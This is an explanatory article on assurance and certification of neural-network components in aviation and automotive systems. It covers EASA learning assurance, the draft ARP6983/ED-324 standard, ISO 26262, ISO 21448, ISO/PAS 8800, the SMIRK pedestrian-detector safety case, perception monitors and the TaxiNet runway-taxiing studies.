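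SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies behind many aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the committee says that people write ordinary software for other people to read and audit, whereas training produces a detailed design that nobody can directly understand or trace to the function's purpose.

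### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed to fill this gap with "learning assurance", which shifts the evidence towards the data, the learning process and its verification (Aviation Today, 2021). Developers have to show that they found and corrected errors in that process, and that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, including on new and slightly altered inputs.

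Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA and the company Daedalean turned this into a W by adding a second V for the data and the training. For the taxiing network, the extra evidence would include:

- checks that the pictures are correctly labelled and suit the conditions in which the aircraft will taxi
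- a record of how each version of the network came about, from the raw pictures to the training runs
- performance on independent pictures, with a numerical limit on how much worse it could be on new ones
- a demonstration that converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer did not make it worse

The training record restores some traceability. If the aircraft drifts at dusk, an investigator can find every dusk picture used to train that version of the network, but still can't find the weights responsible.

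A simple way to calculate the numerical limit is Hoeffding's inequality. If a network fails on a share e of n independent test inputs, then with confidence 1 − α:

true failure rate ≤ e + √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

If a component fails on 5% of 10,000 test pictures, its true failure rate is at most about 6.2%, with 95% confidence (α = 0.05). As with counts of failure-free tests, this limit holds only if the test pictures come from the same distribution as the pictures the component will receive in operation.

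Coverage is measured over the operating conditions instead of the code. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) splits EASA's demand into completeness (the data include the combinations of conditions) and representativeness (the combinations appear in the right proportions). It may be hard to achieve both with one dataset. For example, if snow makes up 1% of taxiing, a representative set of 1,000 pictures has only about ten with snow.

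### The aviation rules in December 2026

Learning assurance is still mostly in draft form. EASA published NPA 2025-07, its proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add them to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In a September 2026 summary for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal but not the second.

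EASA's concept papers give developers an early view of what it expects. The second issue, from March 2024, includes a Boeing automatic taxiing system as an example. EASA states that this issue is not yet definitive guidance. EASA published the proposed third issue on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation.

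EASA also managed a two-year study, MLEAP, to find methods that developers could use to meet its objectives. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, the firms Airbus Protect and Numalis and the French measurement laboratory LNE carried it out. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists three technical tasks: assessing whether datasets are complete and representative, quantifying how well a network generalises, and verifying its robustness. The same problems make coverage scores, statistical bounds and robustness proofs hard to interpret, so EASA's objectives require evidence that is still hard to produce.

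The joint committee's standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is not out yet. The committee aimed for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The August 2025 draft covers only supervised learning in networks that stay fixed once in use. It goes up to level C, so it excludes the two most critical levels, A and B. The committee's summary of that draft includes requirements on performance, data quality and process, but no coverage target for the network's structure.

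*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) reports that EASA was mainly concerned about the draft's timetable, while the FAA objected that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network instead of on the finished network. The FAA wants measurements of the network itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The FAA has a point, because good evidence about the development process would not reveal that a particular retrained version can no longer handle dusk.

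The FAA has agreed on acceptable evidence for one real component. Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, and submitted the network's design, training data, operating conditions and test results. The function is design assurance level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, so testers can use that algorithm as an oracle to check the network's outputs, which they could not do for a network that processes camera images.

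### Three standards for cars

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in cars, deals with malfunctions, such as a memory error that corrupts a weight. Engineers rate each hazard from A to D by how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and whether the driver could prevent it. A rating of D brings the strictest rules. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops where Swedish car-industry experts confirmed that the standard fits DNNs badly. For example, it requires code inspections and structural coverage, which reveal little about learned weights.

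A network can also miss a pedestrian when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers this case. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, use a road sign to show how such failures arise. The training data contain no stop signs of a certain design, which leaves a weakness in the network. When the car meets such a sign, the network misreads it and the car fails to stop. The error does no harm if the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also means "stop".

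Under ISO 21448, developers are expected to test known dangerous scenarios, argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable, and keep monitoring cars on the road. The argument about unknown scenarios is the hard part. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to list every property of the world that matters, so a description of operating conditions is always coarse.

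ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It covers both malfunctions and insufficient performance, and so connects the other two standards. It is a "publicly available specification", a step short of a full international standard. All three leave much of the argument to the developer, who must decide which evidence is enough for a particular component.

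### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

Developers usually present that argument as a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) explains how to build one for a learned component in six stages. The most complete public example is in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022), which covers an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. A radar detects an object ahead, a DNN decides from a camera image whether it is a pedestrian, and the car brakes if a collision is close.

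| AMLAS stage | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason |
| 2. Requirements | Set numerical targets for the detector |
| 3. Data | Simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with other objects |
| 4. Training | Trained a standard detector with about 7.5 million parameters |
| 5. Verification | Had engineers from another company test it on data kept out of development |
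| 6. Deployment | Planned tests of the whole braking system in 38 basic scenarios |

The work produces 34 documents and other items of evidence, even though SMIRK operates only on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

Each stage has to support the next. The system should consult the detector when a collision is less than four seconds away, which at 70 km/h means within about 78 metres. The team therefore required 93% accuracy within 80 metres. The detector also had to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and make at most one false detection per 1,000 images. In 99% of five-image sequences, it could miss the pedestrian in no more than one image.

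The data requirements follow from these targets. The simulated pedestrians had to cover all walking angles, speeds up to 15 km/h and distances from 10 to 100 metres. The team used three of the simulator's eight human figures for development, two for internal tests and three for the final verification. The only child and the only construction worker were in the verification group, so the detector had to recognise both without having trained on them. This is a stricter test than a random split, which would have put nearly identical pictures of the same figure in both the training and test data.

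### Where the argument is weakest

The most doubtful step is the one from the numerical targets to the claim that the car is safe. The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries.

The same percentage can also describe very different detectors. A 7% miss rate could mean that the detector loses each pedestrian in about one image in 14, which hardly matters at ten images a second. Or it could mean that one pedestrian in 14 is invisible to it in every image. The requirement about sequences is meant to rule out the second case, and it is stricter than it looks. If misses were independent, a 7% miss rate would satisfy the limit of one miss in five images only 95.8% of the time:

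0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.958

To reach 99%, the miss rate would have to fall to about 3.3%. The target would be even harder to reach if misses clustered on particular pedestrians.

The evidence also covers a narrow range of pedestrians and objects. Three human figures cannot represent the people on a real road, and the objects that should not trigger emergency braking are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. Borg and colleagues list the limited value of such simulated negative examples among their main lessons, and say that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

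For the system tests, the team listed 2,430 combinations of conditions involving a pedestrian and picked 25 scenarios that cover every pair of conditions. It then planned a second run of each scenario with small random changes. Four of the 25 scenarios use a human figure from the training data. Even if the 25 were a random sample from real use and all passed, they would rule out only failure probabilities above about 11%.

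The safety case still has some value despite these weak points. Because the team wrote down every step and published the data, a reader can find weaknesses that would not be visible from a single accuracy figure.

### Can the rest of the system catch the errors?

Engineers add safeguards to perception networks that can catch the networks' errors. SMIRK brakes the car only if three checks pass: the radar detects an object on a collision course, a second network classifies the image as similar to the training data, and a set of rules finds nothing physically implausible, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.

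Requiring the radar and the camera network to agree reduces unnecessary braking but increases missed pedestrians. Suppose the radar misses 2% of pedestrians and the camera network misses 7%, independently. If both must detect a pedestrian before the car brakes, the car misses 1 − 0.98 × 0.93, or about 8.9%. If either is enough, it misses 0.14%, but it brakes for every false alarm from either sensor. SMIRK's developers favoured agreement because a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian, whereas nobody can counteract sudden unnecessary braking. A driverless car would need a different balance because it has no driver to brake when the system misses someone.

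The check for unfamiliar images works much like the VAE validators for generated tests. The team had to switch it off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was too unreliable. The team also decided that an object rejected once stays rejected, so if the autoencoder wrongly rejects the first image of a real pedestrian, later and clearer images cannot correct the mistake.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, propose sending control to a conventional program when a monitor detects unfamiliar input. Certifiers could assess that program by established methods, but the fallback works only if the monitor detects the unfamiliar input. The researchers tested the simplest probability score, 1 minus the highest class probability, as a monitor for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91.9% accuracy. The monitor's ROC-AUC for separating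 unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones was 85.7%. Some of the classifier's wrong answers had the lowest scores of all, so no threshold could have removed every error without rejecting everything. The test was somewhat too hard, since some of the "unfamiliar" photographs showed animals and vehicles like those in the training data.

Even a much better monitor can be impractical when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of those but also rejects 5% of ordinary pictures. In 1,000 pictures, it raises about 50 false alarms and one true one. At ten pictures a second, a taxiing aircraft would get a false alarm every two seconds on average. Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the system responds, but this delays the response, and false alarms may still get through because they tend to occur together on similar pictures.

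A network can also handle an unfamiliar kind of sign correctly and fail on an ordinary one. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs gives no warning of that failure.

Certifiers give only limited credit for such safeguards. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not let developers lower the assurance level of a learned component just because it is part of a larger system, and it will not initially accept learned components that contain level A or B items.

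### Keeping an aircraft on the centreline

TaxiNet, a neural network for runway taxiing, has become a common test case for these safeguards. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a version with 24 layers. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to the line, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft should always stay within 1.5 metres of the line.

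A single bad estimate rarely breaks that requirement. At 25 knots, an aircraft pointing 2 degrees off course moves sideways by about 0.45 metres a second, so it takes more than three seconds to drift 1.5 metres. At ten pictures a second, the network makes over 30 estimates in that time, and any of them can correct the error, so the dangerous failures are those that persist across many pictures.

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) calculated the starting positions from which a simulated aircraft would leave the runway. It compared a system that always has the aircraft's true position with one that relies on a neural network. The network added failures mainly near the runway's edges. In one case, it mistook another runway marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered that marking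 with a patch in the images, the aircraft completed its path, which confirmed the cause.

This failure is a problem for methods that treat errors as independent. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces the camera and network with a table of how often the network confuses one position with another, then calculates the probability that the aircraft reaches an unsafe state. Suppose the network wrongly reports "on the line" for 10% of pictures taken to the left of the line. A model that draws each error separately gives a 0.1% chance of three such errors in a row. But if a runway marking causes the first error and also appears in the next two pictures, the chance could be close to 10%.

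A run-time shield restricts what the controller may do when the position is uncertain. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) divides the aircraft's state into 15 possibilities. For each picture, a statistical method called conformal prediction returns a set of possible states. Developers calibrate the method on labelled pictures so that the set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. For example, if the set contains "on the line" and "left of the line", the shield blocks a left turn that would be safe only from the line. At 95%, about one set in 20 leaves out the true state, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real pictures differ from the calibration pictures. A higher probability gives larger sets, for which the shield may allow no action.

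Other parts of the system can also fail. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) traces the same hazard, straying too far from the centreline, to causes including invisible runway markings and a controller that steers away without reason. A monitor on the camera network might detect the invisible markings, but it could not detect or correct the controller's error.

### Testing the component and testing the whole system

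A component is easy to test on recorded pictures, but the pictures do not change in response to its errors. Suppose two versions of a taxiing network are both wrong by 1.6 metres on every recorded picture, so the average size of their errors is the same. The first always places the aircraft too far left, so the aircraft settles 1.6 metres off the line and breaks Boeing's limit. The second errs left and right in turn, and its errors largely cancel as the aircraft taxis.

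In work that Borg and colleagues cite, Haq and colleagues compared tests on recorded images with tests in a simulator for networks that steer cars. Many safety violations that appeared in the simulator did not show up in tests on recorded images. But large errors on recorded images always led to serious violations in the simulator. Tests on recorded images can therefore give good reason to reject a steering network, but only weak reason to accept one.

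A detector can also fail component tests in ways that do not matter. SMIRK's developers count a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes is at least half of their combined area. In one image the overlap was only 0.3, partly because a tiny visible part of the pedestrian had stretched the labelled box. This counts as a false detection, but the detector had found a real person, and braking would have been right.

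Whole-system tests can also miss faults. If the radar or the driver makes up for a missed detection, the test passes and the fault stays hidden until that safeguard fails too. A test also passes if the car stops just short of a pedestrian, so SMIRK's test plan records the smallest distance to the pedestrian and the moment of braking, as well as whether there was a collision. Simulated driving takes longer than running a network on stored images, so testers can try fewer cases.

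It is less clear how far simulated results carry over to real roads and runways. Haq and colleagues found that steering networks made similar errors on simulated and real recorded images, but in the in-car comparison of rendered and real scenes, about one simulated result in nine was misleading. Abrecht and colleagues caution that synthetic data may lack small details that nobody thought to specify, whereas recordings from varied real conditions capture them.
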